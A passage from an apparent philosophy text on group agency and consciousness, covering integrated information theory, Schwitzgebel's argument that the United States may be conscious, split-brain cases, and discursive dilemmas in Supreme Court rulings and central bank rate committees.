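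His account does apply to the work an AI system does for a company. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. The airline refused to pay, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. On Ludwig's view, the chatbot could be a spokesperson, like Maria, only if it could exercise agency of its own in that role. Otherwise it was more like a printed price list, which can also commit a company. The airline would be responsible either way, so the ruling doesn't show whether the chatbot was an agent.

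Rupert's argument also applies to AI systems, because it doesn't depend on what a system's parts are. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that several language models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long text, and worst when it was in the middle. People show a similar pattern when they recall a list of words, but Rupert's standard would require more than this similarity. If people have to count backwards for half a minute after hearing the list, they recall the last few words only slightly better than the middle ones, but still recall the first few much better. Researchers could test whether a stretch of irrelevant text has the same effect on a language model.

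## The view that a mind needs a single stream

While Anna carries the table upstairs, she sees the landing, feels the weight in her arms and hears Ben complaining, all as parts of one experience. Two departments of the bicycle company may also work at the same time, but perhaps nothing unites their activities in this way. According to some theories, consciousness requires this kind of unity. But the theories differ on what the unity is, and a group could have it in one sense and lack it in another.

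### A central exchange or a single subject

One requirement, that a mind integrate its processing into a single stream, comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Baars describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly have no access to each other's results. A central workspace takes in a little information at a time and passes it to the whole system. Anna's visual system may register hundreds of details of the staircase, but once information about the loose carpet enters the workspace, she can mention the carpet to Ben, remember it and plan her next step around it.

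A company could have such an exchange. Suppose the bicycle company's managers meet every Monday and have time for five items. Only the repair shop knows about a faulty brake cable until someone puts it on the agenda, and then the designers, the sales staff and the lawyers can all respond to it. List accepts that global workspace theory would in principle allow groups to be conscious. But he shares a doubt raised by the philosopher David Chalmers, that the theory doesn't explain why information in the workspace should be felt as well as made available.

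Chalmers distinguished phenomenal consciousness from awareness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action. List thinks groups can certainly have awareness. The FBI, for example, can be aware of a fact in an investigation. His university has something like sleep, since its offices close for the vacation and they respond only to emergencies.

The other demand is for one subject of experience. It comes mainly from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) start from properties that they think every conceivable experience has. One is integration. Someone looking at a bedroom sees its left and right sides together, and a single experience could not be split so that one person had the left side and another had the right. Another is exclusion, meaning that an experience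 has a definite border. It includes the whole visual field, for example, but not the area behind one's head. The theory then identifies consciousness with physical systems whose causal powers have the same properties.

The company's Monday meeting is a central exchange whether or not the company feels anything. Conversely, Tononi and Boly think that even an experience of pure darkness and silence is immensely rich, although someone having it may be doing nothing that needs coordination. They also claim that present-day computers could become functionally equivalent to people and still experience nothing.

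### The weakest cut

List explains how integrated information theory measures integration, using a simplified definition from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson:

1. Divide the system's components into two parts, A and B.
2. Keep A's present state, set B's at random, and measure how uncertain A's next state becomes. This quantity, EI(B→A), shows how much A depends on B.
3. Do the same in the other direction and add the results: EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).
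4. Find the division with the lowest total relative to the size of its smaller part. The total for that division is the system's integrated information, Φ.

When two switches each copy the other's last position, each depends completely on the other, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch reversed its own position instead, Φ would be zero. Two copying pairs that aren't connected to each other still have 2 bits each, but the four switches together have none, because one can cut between the pairs without changing what either does. A weak connection between the pairs would raise Φ for all four switches above zero, though it could still be less than 2 bits.

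Overlapping systems can therefore all have some integrated information, and the exclusion rule determines which of them is conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), which uses a more elaborate measure, applies the rule in steps. One finds the set of units with the highest value, excludes every set that overlaps with it, and repeats the process with the sets that remain.

Tononi and Christof Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), apply the rule to two people talking. The pair has some integrated information because each person affects the other, but much less than either brain has alone. Under the rule, each person has an experience and the pair has none. Likewise, the citizens of the United States each have experiences, but the country doesn't. In a small artificial example, five interacting systems have a value of 0.19 each and the larger system they form has 0.03, so the five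 have experiences and the larger system doesn't have even a faint one.

This fits a thought experiment by William James. If twelve men each think of a different word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking the whole sentence, however close together they stand. But the men don't interact, so the example doesn't show what would happen if they did.

It is also unclear whether the rule follows from the nature of experience. Anna's experience may have a definite border, but a larger experience that included hers could have one too. To exclude the larger one, the theory needs a further principle, maximal existence, under which only the most integrated of the competing systems exists in its own right. Tononi has also appealed to Occam's razor, the advice not to posit more things than necessary. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, replies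 that it is often unclear what counts as unnecessary when one thing is part of another. A hydrogen atom, for example, exists as well as its proton and electron.

Schwitzgebel also imagines an election with so many connected ballot questions that the electorate becomes almost as integrated as a single human brain. One more postal vote could then make the electorate more integrated than any voter's brain. The exclusion rule would have the strange consequence that all the voters lose consciousness at that moment, although they would go on talking and filling in their ballots as before.

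One could keep Φ as a measure but weaken or drop the exclusion rule, and *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017) suggests developing such a version of the theory. The study estimated Φ for groups of people and for computers on the internet. Higher values were correlated with better group performance in two cases, and the internet's value rose over time. These results are not evidence that the groups felt anything, since a group that exchanges more information might perform better without feeling anything.

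### Why List thinks companies feel almost nothing

List gives three reasons, none of which depends on the exclusion rule, for thinking that Φ is very low for a typical company, court or state. First, such groups consist of fairly self-contained units, so cutting the connections between departments would not greatly change what happens inside each. Second, if a random process replaced part of the board, the remaining directors would still respond sensibly and keep some order. Third, most of a group's information processing happens inside its members' heads, and the connections between them add only a moderate amount. He concludes that a group's Φ would not come close to that of a rat or a mouse.

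The argument depends only on the claim that high integration is necessary for much consciousness. This helps List answer an objection from Aaronson, who described a system that would only perform mechanical calculations yet have an enormous Φ. If such a system isn't conscious, integration is not sufficient for consciousness, but it may still be necessary.

Some evidence suggests that integration matters. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but is much less integrated, and it seems to contribute little to consciousness. When researchers stimulate the cortex of a conscious person with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and varied. In dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. But these findings are about brains and don't show how to compare a brain with a company.

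Nobody has calculated Φ for a company. List's first reason seems the strongest, because a single weak cut is enough to make Φ low. The second is less secure, because a director who listens to her colleagues may vote very differently if they start speaking at random, and that dependence counts toward Φ whether or not she votes sensibly. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, because a group could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though its experience would be unlike a person's.

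### Rabbits, antheads and the United States

Schwitzgebel addresses materialists, who think that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. His argument has four steps:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Intelligent aliens that behaved much as people do would be conscious too, even if they were made very differently.
3. Some of these aliens could have bodies in scattered pieces, or be made up of smaller animals. There could therefore be conscious groups, and since rabbits are conscious, such groups needn't be clever.
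4. The United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains conscious, and has them to a greater degree than a rabbit.

His best example for the third step is the "anthead", a creature that resembles a woolly mammoth but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. The anthead understands Shakespeare, although none of its insects do. It learns English, takes a job and falls in love, but it thinks about ten times more slowly than a human. Someone who met one at work would decide that it had feelings without needing to know what was in its head.

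For the fourth step, Schwitzgebel points out that the United States defends itself, monitors its own population and announces its attitudes to other countries. He also estimates how much information its people exchange. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one three-hundredth of what reaches those cells counts as information from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections.

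This figure doesn't contradict List, because it measures total traffic, whereas Φ depends on the weakest cut. A country could carry a vast amount of video and still divide into regions that would work much the same without each other. Schwitzgebel himself says a huge download wouldn't make anything conscious. His argument relies instead on what the country does with its information.

Schwitzgebel and List both think that the United States is at least a candidate for real psychological states, and List accepts that its Φ is above zero. They disagree about whether sophisticated processing and flexible, self-protecting behaviour are enough for experience. Schwitzgebel treats them as enough unless someone gives an independent reason to require more. List also requires the parts to depend on one another so closely that dividing the system anywhere would substantially change at least one side.

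Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, another reason to exclude the United States. Perhaps a conscious being's abilities must come mainly from the relations between its parts, whereas a country's come mainly from the intelligence of its citizens. If two little people in an anthead's hump ran it by talking to each other, it seems reasonable to say that the anthead would contain two minds and no third. Schwitzgebel replies that much human thinking also happens in specialised subsystems that then share their results, as global workspace theory itself describes. He adds that 300 million people exchange far more information than two do. This is a fair reply to a strict version of the principle, but it leaves open how much of a being's abilities must come from the relations between its parts.

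In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), Kammerer proposes a different principle to block the conclusion. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle might not exclude actual groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and that it looks ad hoc. An ad hoc principle could still be true, but a materialist who adopts one only to avoid concluding that the United States is conscious is assuming that it isn't, which is the point in dispute.

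### A nation that imitates a brain

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block asked his readers to imagine that the people of China spend an hour imitating a brain. Each person has a radio and does the job of a neuron, sending signals to others according to simple rules. Together they control an artificial body. Block thought it absurd to suppose that this arrangement would have experiences of its own, even if it had the same functional organisation as a human mind.

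The idea wouldn't work in practice. A billion people are about a hundred times too few, and if each took a second to do a step that takes a neuron five milliseconds, an hour of brain activity would take more than eight days. But these problems don't explain why the idea seems absurd, since few people would change their minds if there were more participants and they worked faster.

The absurdity may come from looking at the parts. A visitor walking among Anna's neurons would see cells exchanging chemicals and nothing that looked like the feeling of a heavy table. The absurdity may also come from the parts being people with minds of their own, but another of Block's examples makes this doubtful. Suppose tiny conscious organisms entered someone's brain and each took over the work of a neuron. The person would talk and act as before, and it seems wrong to say they would lose consciousness merely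 because their new parts were conscious.

The intuition isn't universal, either. List mentions a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz in which people were much more willing to credit groups with intentions than with feelings. But he also cites later work by Bryce Huebner and colleagues suggesting that this reluctance about feelings depends partly on culture.

Block's nation would presumably have a global workspace, because it copies a brain that has one. According to integrated information theory, it would have no experience as long as each participant's brain was more integrated than the whole network. The nation could therefore meet the first demand without meeting the second, and anyone who accepts only the first needs a reason other than Block's intuition to say that the nation feels nothing. Accepting that it does feel something wouldn't settle whether a real country does, because a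 real country's citizens aren't organised like a brain.

### Minds that can't be counted

The demand for a single stream assumes that streams can be counted. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) argues that sometimes there may be no definite number. Its example, borrowed from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, is a computer called Aleph that orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 robots on the surface. There is one mind if Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only supply pictures and sound, but there are 201 if Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange only brief messages.

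Between these extremes, some of the thinking happens in the robots and some in Aleph, and the connections are fast and direct. Suppose sixteen robots judge a field of flowers to be 50 per cent blue and four judge it 70 per cent blue. Aleph combines their judgments into an estimate of 54 per cent and sends it back, and some robots revise their views. When Aleph checks what one of the robots now thinks, it may be asking somebody else or examining its own mind. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that in some such systems neither description is definitely right.

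They argue that one could strengthen the connections bit by bit until 201 minds had become one. It would be surprising if a single extra bit always made the difference. A system might suddenly change its whole way of working, as water does when it cools and freezes, but there is no reason to expect this in every such system, or at exactly the point where the number of minds changes.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue against the idea that experience has sharp boundaries even where nothing else does. In their example, the 200 robots share a processor that produces 999,999 of each robot's experiences. Each robot also has one experience of its own, such as a faint circle at the edge of its vision. A switch turns these private experiences off. If the 200 minds then become one, an almost unnoticeable change in experience has caused an enormous change in the number of minds. If 200 minds remain, they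 all have exactly the same experiences, produced by the same machinery.

A defender of integrated information theory can accept a sharp boundary, because there is normally a fact about which system has the highest value. The drawback, as in the election example, is that the boundary might be crossed without anyone inside or outside the system noticing. The argument for uncountable minds assumes that the number of minds depends on how closely the parts are connected. Anyone who thinks that each subject is a simple, further fact will reject that assumption.

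### Divided brains

Split-brain patients raise doubts about whether every human being has a single stream. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. These patients usually behave much like anyone else in daily life, but from the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found a division using special tests.

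Each half of the brain receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech. If the word "key" appears briefly on the left, a patient may say he saw nothing but pick out a key by touch with his left hand. In one famous test, researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. His right hand chose a picture of a chicken and his left hand a picture of a shovel. When the researchers asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

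Sperry concluded that such patients have two streams of consciousness. The philosopher Tim Bayne has suggested that they have one stream, which switches between the hemispheres. Elizabeth Schechter argues that a patient has two minds but is one person. Thomas Nagel proposed in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson take a similar view of such cases.

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the standard account of the findings. They tested two split-brain patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their visual field. But the patients could not compare shapes on the left with shapes on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. Gazzaniga and others replied that one hemisphere may pick up cues from movements the other makes,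 and that some information can travel through deeper connections the surgeon left intact. With only two patients, the results can't exclude these explanations.

In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo discusses the Hogan twins, whose brains are connected by a bridge between their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses. The twins report seeing through each other's eyes. If both had access to a single pleasure, it would be unclear whether to count it once or twice, though Sebo is inclined to count it once.

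None of this casts doubt on whether split-brain patients are agents. A patient can decide to go shopping, make a list and come home with what was on it, and we can know this without knowing how many streams of consciousness he has. If he had two, his decision would still explain the trip. This is a good reason not to require a single subject of experience for agency.

### Agency without experience

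One can accept this about people and still think that an agent needs some experience. In *Can groups believe that p?*, Overgaard (2019) reports an argument he developed with Alessandro Salice. They hold that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to consciously judge that its content is true. Anna believes that her train will be late even while she is thinking about coffee, because she would consciously judge that it will be late if the question came up. If a football team has no consciousness of its own, it has no beliefs in this sense.

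If Overgaard and Salice are right, List can't hold that groups are agents but have no experiences, because his own definition requires an agent to have beliefs. He can reply that the bicycle company's forecast functions as a belief, and that a conscious judgment would add nothing to the explanation of what the company does. But their claim is about what belief is, so explaining the company's behavior without conscious judgment isn't enough to refute it.

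If agency does not require consciousness, a company with a Φ close to zero can still be an agent, and so can a computer that feels nothing. In that case, running many conversations at once without a single subject to experience them does not count against an AI model's agency either. An agent still needs to integrate its processing enough to reconcile its plans, but a company can do that through a weekly meeting.

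Consciousness may still matter to what others owe an agent. List suggests that only beings capable of experience have rights for their own sake. On this view, an oil company should answer for its spills, but it should have a right to free speech only if that right serves individual people. The view depends on a link between experience and moral standing that some philosophers question. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* defends the idea that things can go well or badly for a group itself, and rejects the usual formulation of the rule that only conscious beings have well-being. If that is correct, we could not conclude that a company's interests count only through those of its members just because the company feels nothing.

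## Courts and central banks tested against the conditions

Many appeal courts and central banks come close to publishing what each member thought before a decision, which companies rarely do. Researchers can therefore check claims about group agents against these records. Both kinds of institution also decide through small committees of experts who often disagree, which makes them a hard test of unity in particular.

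### Fourteen Supreme Court cases

In 1949 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether residents of Washington, DC, could use the federal courts to sue people from the states. The Constitution opens those courts to disputes between citizens of different states, and Washington isn't in any state. Congress had passed a law that let its residents sue anyway. There were two possible reasons to uphold the law: Washington might count as a state for this purpose, or Congress might have a separate power to open the courts. The nine justices divided like this:

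| | Does Washington count as a state? | Does Congress have a separate power? | Is the law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three justices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two justices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Four justices | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Five justices upheld the law, although seven rejected the first reason for upholding it and six rejected the second. This is a discursive dilemma in which either reason alone would have been enough to uphold the law.

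*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses cases like this to test whether the Court has a mind of its own. If the Court is a rational agent, it should have a reason for its ruling, and later judges should treat the reason given in the lead opinion as the Court's, even though most justices rejected it. If "the Court held" only means that most justices held it, later judges should rely on the ruling and give the reasons less weight.

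The study started from a list of 146 dilemmas that Matthew Hitt had found among the Court's decisions from 1946 to 2010, about two a year from a court that usually decided more than seventy cases a year. Only five were suitable, because the test requires a holding that a majority accepted and two competing premises for it that each had only minority support. A search with o3, an OpenAI language model, and checks by hand brought the total to 16, but two were too recent for the citation database. For the remaining 14, another model, GPT-5, classified each later citation as positive, negative or neutral.

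Of the fourteen cases, later courts treated the majority's holding more favourably than the lead opinion's premise in nine, less favourably in three and equally in two. Compared with the premise of the justices who agreed only with the result, the holding did better in eleven cases, worse in two and equally well in one. It did better than both premises in only seven. The study infers that the Court's views can be traced to the majority of its members, and that the discursive dilemma is a problem for designers of voting procedures rather than evidence of group minds. This fits Ludwig's view that a committee's "mind" may contain only a handful of thoughts.

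The evidence is modest. In the comparison with the lead opinion, a test that accounts for the size of the differences gives a p-value just under 0.04, but a simple count of wins and losses gives 0.073, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern also has another possible explanation. Rich and Knowlton (2025) point out in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* that the Supreme Court has told other courts that, when no set of reasons has a majority, they can take the holding to be the specific statements with which a majority clearly agrees. Judges who followed this guidance would produce the study's results whether or not the Court had a mind.

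Even if one accepts the results, they show which views the Court has, not that it has none. Its holding that Washington's residents can sue has guided other courts since 1949, which is the role a belief plays on the functional account. The Court had no view, though, about why they can sue. This is awkward for List and Pettit, who think a group must generally avoid such gaps to perform well as an agent. But such gaps occur in only a few cases a year, and most people also hold some opinions they couldn't justify.

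### Judges who reason as a team

In his 2005 article *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule criticised theorists who recommend a method of interpreting the law because of the good it would do if all judges used it. A judge controls only one vote and can't commit colleagues or successors to the same method. The best method for the judiciary as a whole may therefore be a bad one for a judge who would be the only one using it.

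A different version of the "they" view is an objection to treating a majority's attitude as the group's. Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, considers a law school in which most of the lecturers prefer black to other colours. It would be odd to say that the law school prefers black. Tan, who is discussing parliaments, nonetheless defends the view that a majority's intention can be the group's. For courts, the objection is fairly easy to answer, because judges vote under a rule that makes the result the court's decision, and officials then enforce it. Nobody has agreed that a count of favourite colours will settle anything for the law school.

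That still leaves Vermeule's problem of coordination. *The judicial community and team reasoning* (Gold, 2022) applies an extension of game theory to such problems. Suppose two judges of the same court are writing rulings in similar cases, and each must choose between an old legal test and a clearer new one. The best outcome is that both use the new test. The next best is that both use the old one, and the worst is that they choose differently, which leaves the law unclear. A judge who asks "What should I do, given what my colleague will do?" can't answer until she knows his choice, which depends in turn on hers. If each judge instead asks "What should we do?", both can see that it is best for them both to use the new test, and each can do their part.

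Gold argues that courts can use team reasoning, and that it also works where some participants have authority over others or don't care about the shared aim. On her account, participants don't need to know who the others are. She disagrees on this point with Scott Shapiro, who extended Bratman's theory of joint action to legal systems but kept a requirement of common knowledge that seems implausible in large groups. Her account suits judges well, since they may be continuing a line of decisions that began before they were born.

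Whether this answers Vermeule depends on what the other judges do. If one judge adopts the new test for the good of the court and her colleague keeps to the old one, she helps cause the confusion she wanted to avoid. Asking what "we" should do also isn't enough to make a court an agent, because Anna and Ben can ask the same thing when the table gets stuck. Gold treats a team and a group agent as separate ideas, and looks for responsibility in the individuals' reasoning and intentions if the court is a team, or in the court as a whole if it is a group agent.

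### Precedent and a changing bench

The 1949 ruling still stands, although all the justices who voted on it are dead. A precedent gives later judges a reason to decide similar cases the same way, even if they disagree with the original decision.

Two abortion cases show how this can work in one judge's reasoning. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that restricted abortion clinics, and Chief Justice John Roberts dissented. In 2020 the Court considered an almost identical law from Louisiana. Roberts cast the deciding vote to strike it down, and wrote that he still thought the 2016 decision was wrong but that the Court should adhere to it. To explain his vote, one has to mention not only his opinion of the 2016 decision but also what the Court had decided and that he accepted a duty to follow it.

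Precedent is weaker than this example suggests. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Roberts in 2020, died that September, and Amy Coney Barrett succeeded her. In 2022 the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. A deflationist can reasonably say that the change in membership explains this ruling better than anything the Court believed. But continuity requires only that the same entity persist, and it can do so while changing its mind. The majority in 2022 also explained at length why it was right to abandon the earlier decision, which a newly founded court, with no earlier decisions of its own, would not have needed to do.

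Precedent alone doesn't make the Court of 2022 the same agent as the Court of 1949, because it binds other courts too. A trial judge in Ohio has to follow the Supreme Court's rulings without being part of the Supreme Court. Unlike the trial judge, the justices may overrule the Court's earlier decisions, and they are responsible for keeping the decisions they inherit consistent. So precedent supplies the content that a court carries forward, but the offices and powers that pass from judge to judge determine which court that content belongs to.

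### Courts that publish dissents

Rich and Knowlton think that courts are group agents, but unusual ones, because they communicate in two ways. They announce an outcome, such as whether an appeal succeeds, and their judges give written reasons, which may answer a dozen smaller questions. In *R. v. Parranto*, nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada produced four opinions, signed by four, two, two and one of them. Three of the opinions supported the same result, so the outcome was clear even though no set of reasons had a majority. Lawyers call this a plurality decision.

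According to Rich and Knowlton, courts therefore don't face the discursive dilemma in its usual form. A city council deciding whether to close a road must choose between its vote on the reasons and its vote on the road, but a court can keep both. The vote on the outcome decides who wins, the opinions record which judges accepted which reasons, and any smaller question without a majority stays open until it comes up in another case.

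This convincingly explains how courts manage to act, since the losing side pays whatever the judges thought about the premises. But keeping both records doesn't reconcile them. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* recounts that after the 1949 case, some courts followed the justices' votes on the reasons and others followed the outcome. Anyone who wanted to know what the Supreme Court thought about a slightly different law would have found either no answer or two conflicting ones.

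An ordinary dissent does much less damage to a court's unity. If six judges sign one opinion and three sign another, the first is clearly the court's. The second resembles the doubts a person remembers having before she made up her mind, though it may persuade a later bench. Separate opinions threaten a court's unity when they leave its decision without agreed reasons, not simply because they show that the judges disagreed.

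Some courts avoid publishing more than one opinion. Italian courts don't reveal disagreements among their judges in the final decision. The Supreme Court of India decides most cases unanimously, which Rich and Knowlton attribute to a custom of deferring to senior judges. An Italian court could be divided exactly as the US Supreme Court was in 1949 without disclosing it. Secrecy would then make the court more unified only if having to write a single text made the judges settle on a single set of reasons. Deference does produce agreement, but if everyone follows the most senior judge, her beliefs explain the ruling and there is less reason to attribute beliefs to the court.

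### Nine estimates and one interest rate

Central banks have a version of the same problem, with numbers in place of yes and no. Claussen and Røisland (2010), in *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy*, imagine a committee of nine that has agreed to set interest rates by a formula:

r = r* + π* + 1.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

Here r is the interest rate the bank sets. The neutral real rate, r*, is the rate after inflation that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. Inflation is π, and π* is the target for it. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain. Everyone can see that inflation is on its target of 2 per cent, so the third term is zero and the formula becomes r = r* + 2 + 0.5y. Nobody can observe r* or y, and the members' estimates differ:

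| | Neutral real rate | Output gap | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1–3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Members 4–6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 + 2 + 0 = 4.5 |
| Members 7–9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 + 2 + 0 = 4.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

The committee chooses 4.5 per cent if it votes directly on the interest rate, but 4.0 per cent (2.0 + 2 + 0) if it votes on the two inputs and applies the formula. The 2010 paper lists 5.0 as the rate that members 4–6 prefer, but the formula gives 4.5. This error doesn't change the result, because the median of the nine rates is 4.5 either way.

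The median matters because, if each member prefers rates closer to their own estimate, the median rate beats any other rate in a straight majority vote. The Bank of England's decision in August 2025 is an example. According to MNI (2025), a financial news service, four members of its Monetary Policy Committee wanted to keep the rate at 4.25 per cent, four wanted 4 per cent and one, Alan Taylor, wanted 3.75 per cent, so no option had a majority. The Governor, Andrew Bailey, then narrowed the choice to the two higher rates, and Taylor voted for 4 per cent, the median of the nine original positions. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, August 2025* (2025) records the final vote as 5–4. Business Day's *Bank of England cuts rate to 4% in 5-4 vote* (2025) reports that the committee had never before held two votes on a decision.

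A committee could avoid the conflict in the nine-member example by averaging, since the average rate and the rate implied by the average inputs are both about 4.33 per cent. But a member who wanted a higher rate could then pull the average up by exaggerating, which is one reason committees vote.

Claussen and Røisland prove that majority voting can produce such a conflict in two cases. Either the members disagree about two or more inputs, or they disagree about only one and the best interest rate sometimes rises and sometimes falls as that input increases.

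Their example of the second possibility is an ordinary question in economics, which is how strongly prices respond (κ) when the economy speeds up or slows down. Suppose that a shock adds one percentage point to inflation, and that the committee cares about inflation and also, with weight λ, about keeping output steady. In a simple version of their model, the best response is to raise the interest rate by κ/(κ² + λ) percentage points. This rise is largest when κ is neither very small nor very large. If κ is very small, higher interest rates do little to inflation and aren't worth the damage to output. If κ is very large, a small rise is enough.

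Suppose λ is 0.25 and three members estimate κ at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. They will want to raise the rate by 0.69, 1.0 and 0.8 points respectively. If they vote on the rate, the median is 0.8, the choice of the member with the highest estimate of κ. If they vote on κ, the median is 0.5, which implies a rise of 1.0 point. A member could also manipulate a vote on the inputs. If the third member claims to believe that κ is 0.25, her claim becomes the median, and the committee adopts an estimate that none of its members believes. The resulting rise is 0.25/(0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.8 points, exactly what she wanted.

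These conflicts may be much more common in central banks than in courts. When Claussen and Røisland simulated committees that disagreed about two kinds of economic shock, the two ways of voting gave different interest rates at more than two thirds of the meetings. Real committee members talk to each other first, which probably brings their estimates closer together. Neither procedure did better on average in those simulations. When members disagreed about how the economy works, voting on the inputs usually gave better results, except in some cases where members were overconfident in their own estimates.

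### Whose explanation to publish

Once the imaginary committee has chosen 4.5 per cent, it has to tell the public why. Claussen and Røisland (2013), in *Explaining Interest Rate Decisions when the MPC Members Believe in Different Stories*, call a set of estimates a story, and say that a story explains a decision if the formula produces that decision from those estimates. The median story implies 4.0 per cent and the average story implies 4.33, so neither explains the committee's decision. The midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates does imply 4.5 here, but the paper shows that this method doesn't work in general.

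That leaves the bank with the option of publishing the explanation of someone who voted for the winning rate. Members 1–3 think the economy is overheating. Members 4–6 think it isn't, but that the neutral rate has risen. Either explanation accounts for a rate of 4.5 per cent, but six of the nine members would disagree with whichever one the bank published.

A winner's story is also likely to be inaccurate, because it contains one person's estimates rather than the committee's pooled judgement. In the paper's simulations, a score of 1 means a published estimate is as inaccurate as a single member's. With seven members and two inputs, the winner's story scored 0.77 and the median story 0.46. With ten inputs, the winner's story scored 0.96, while the median story stayed at 0.46. If the members also believe in different economic models, the winning model may change from one meeting to the next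 without anyone changing their mind, and the bank's policy will look random.

The bicycle company's forecast counted as its belief because the board and the staff acted on it. A central bank's forecast may not pass that test. If each member votes according to private estimates, and officials then write a report that fits the result, the report doesn't guide the decision. It is more like the split-brain patient's explanation of why he chose the shovel, which was sincere but missed the real cause.

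Claussen and Røisland (2015), in *Monetary policy committees*, describe how real banks differ on this point. The Federal Reserve's committee discusses the state of the economy but votes on the interest rate, and publishes little about the majority's view of the inputs. At the Bank of England and the Swedish Riksbank, members seem to agree on the main parts of a common report first and then take them as given when they vote. A former deputy governor of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, described its procedure as premise-based. Claussen and Røisland recommend at least the mixed procedure to any bank that publishes a common report. The bank's explanation will be incomplete, because each member still judges some questions alone, but it will be consistent with the decision and will have helped to produce it.

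### Published votes and a single voice

The mixed procedure is hard to combine with individual accountability. Members of the Bank of England's committee answer personally for their votes, so they have a reason to rely on their own estimates when these differ from the common forecast. Donald Kohn, who reviewed the committee's procedures in 2001, thought that whatever it published should reflect its "center of gravity", but that this was hard to determine in a committee that emphasized individual accountability.

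In February 2026, for example, the Bank's policymakers voted 5–4 to keep the rate unchanged, with the minority in favour of a cut, according to the minutes reprinted in ActionForex's *(BOE) Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026). Members differed over whether a coming fall in inflation, caused mainly by one-off factors, would be enough to remove the risk that inflation persisted. ActionForex's *BoE holds at 3.75%, 5-4 vote highlights uneasy balance* (2026) reports that three of the five who voted to hold thought a "more prolonged period of restriction" might be necessary. The other two, Bailey and Catherine Mann, were more confident that inflation would settle but wanted more evidence before cutting.

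This was in effect a plurality decision. The Bank's action was definite, but no single account of the risks had the support of five members. The committee as a whole also stated in the minutes that the rate was "likely to be reduced further". An investor who wanted to predict the next cut would have learned more from the members' individual positions than from this statement. Four members already wanted a cut, so the investor needed to ask what would persuade Bailey or Mann.

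List argues that we have to treat some groups as agents in order to explain what they do. But the more a committee reveals about its members, the easier it is for outsiders to explain its decisions by counting members' votes. The European Central Bank publishes accounts of its meetings without saying who voted for what, so outsiders have to explain its decisions by what the bank wants and expects. Still, it would be strange if a bank could become more of an agent by hiding its votes, since publishing them changes only what observers know if the procedure stays the same. Claussen and Røisland also doubt that members always agree when a committee claims to decide by consensus.

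Official votes can conceal disagreement too. Claussen and Røisland report that members of the Bank of England's committee dissented at about 60 per cent of its meetings, while formal dissent at the Federal Reserve was much rarer. Ellen Meade examined the Federal Reserve's discussions and found that its policymakers disagreed about as often as members of the Bank of England's committee dissented, but tended to vote with the chairman in the end.

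Publication can, however, change how members behave. Maier's *How Central Banks Take Decisions* reviews evidence that people make less effort in a group when nobody can identify their contribution. In one experiment, relay swimmers went faster when their individual times were made public. Published votes or minutes give committee members a similar reason to prepare. Seeking consensus may also slow a committee down, because it has to persuade more people before it can change anything. But the economist Alan Blinder warned that a central bank that speaks with "a cacophony of voices" may have no voice at all. If firms and unions can't tell what the bank intends, its statements won't affect the prices and wages they set.

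Blinder's worry is about the authorised voice that Pettit thinks is important to group agents. The Bank of England seems to keep such a voice even though it publishes its split votes, because everyone knows that the majority's rate is the Bank's rate. Its voice is less clear on the reasons for that rate and on what it will do next.

### How the two institutions meet the conditions

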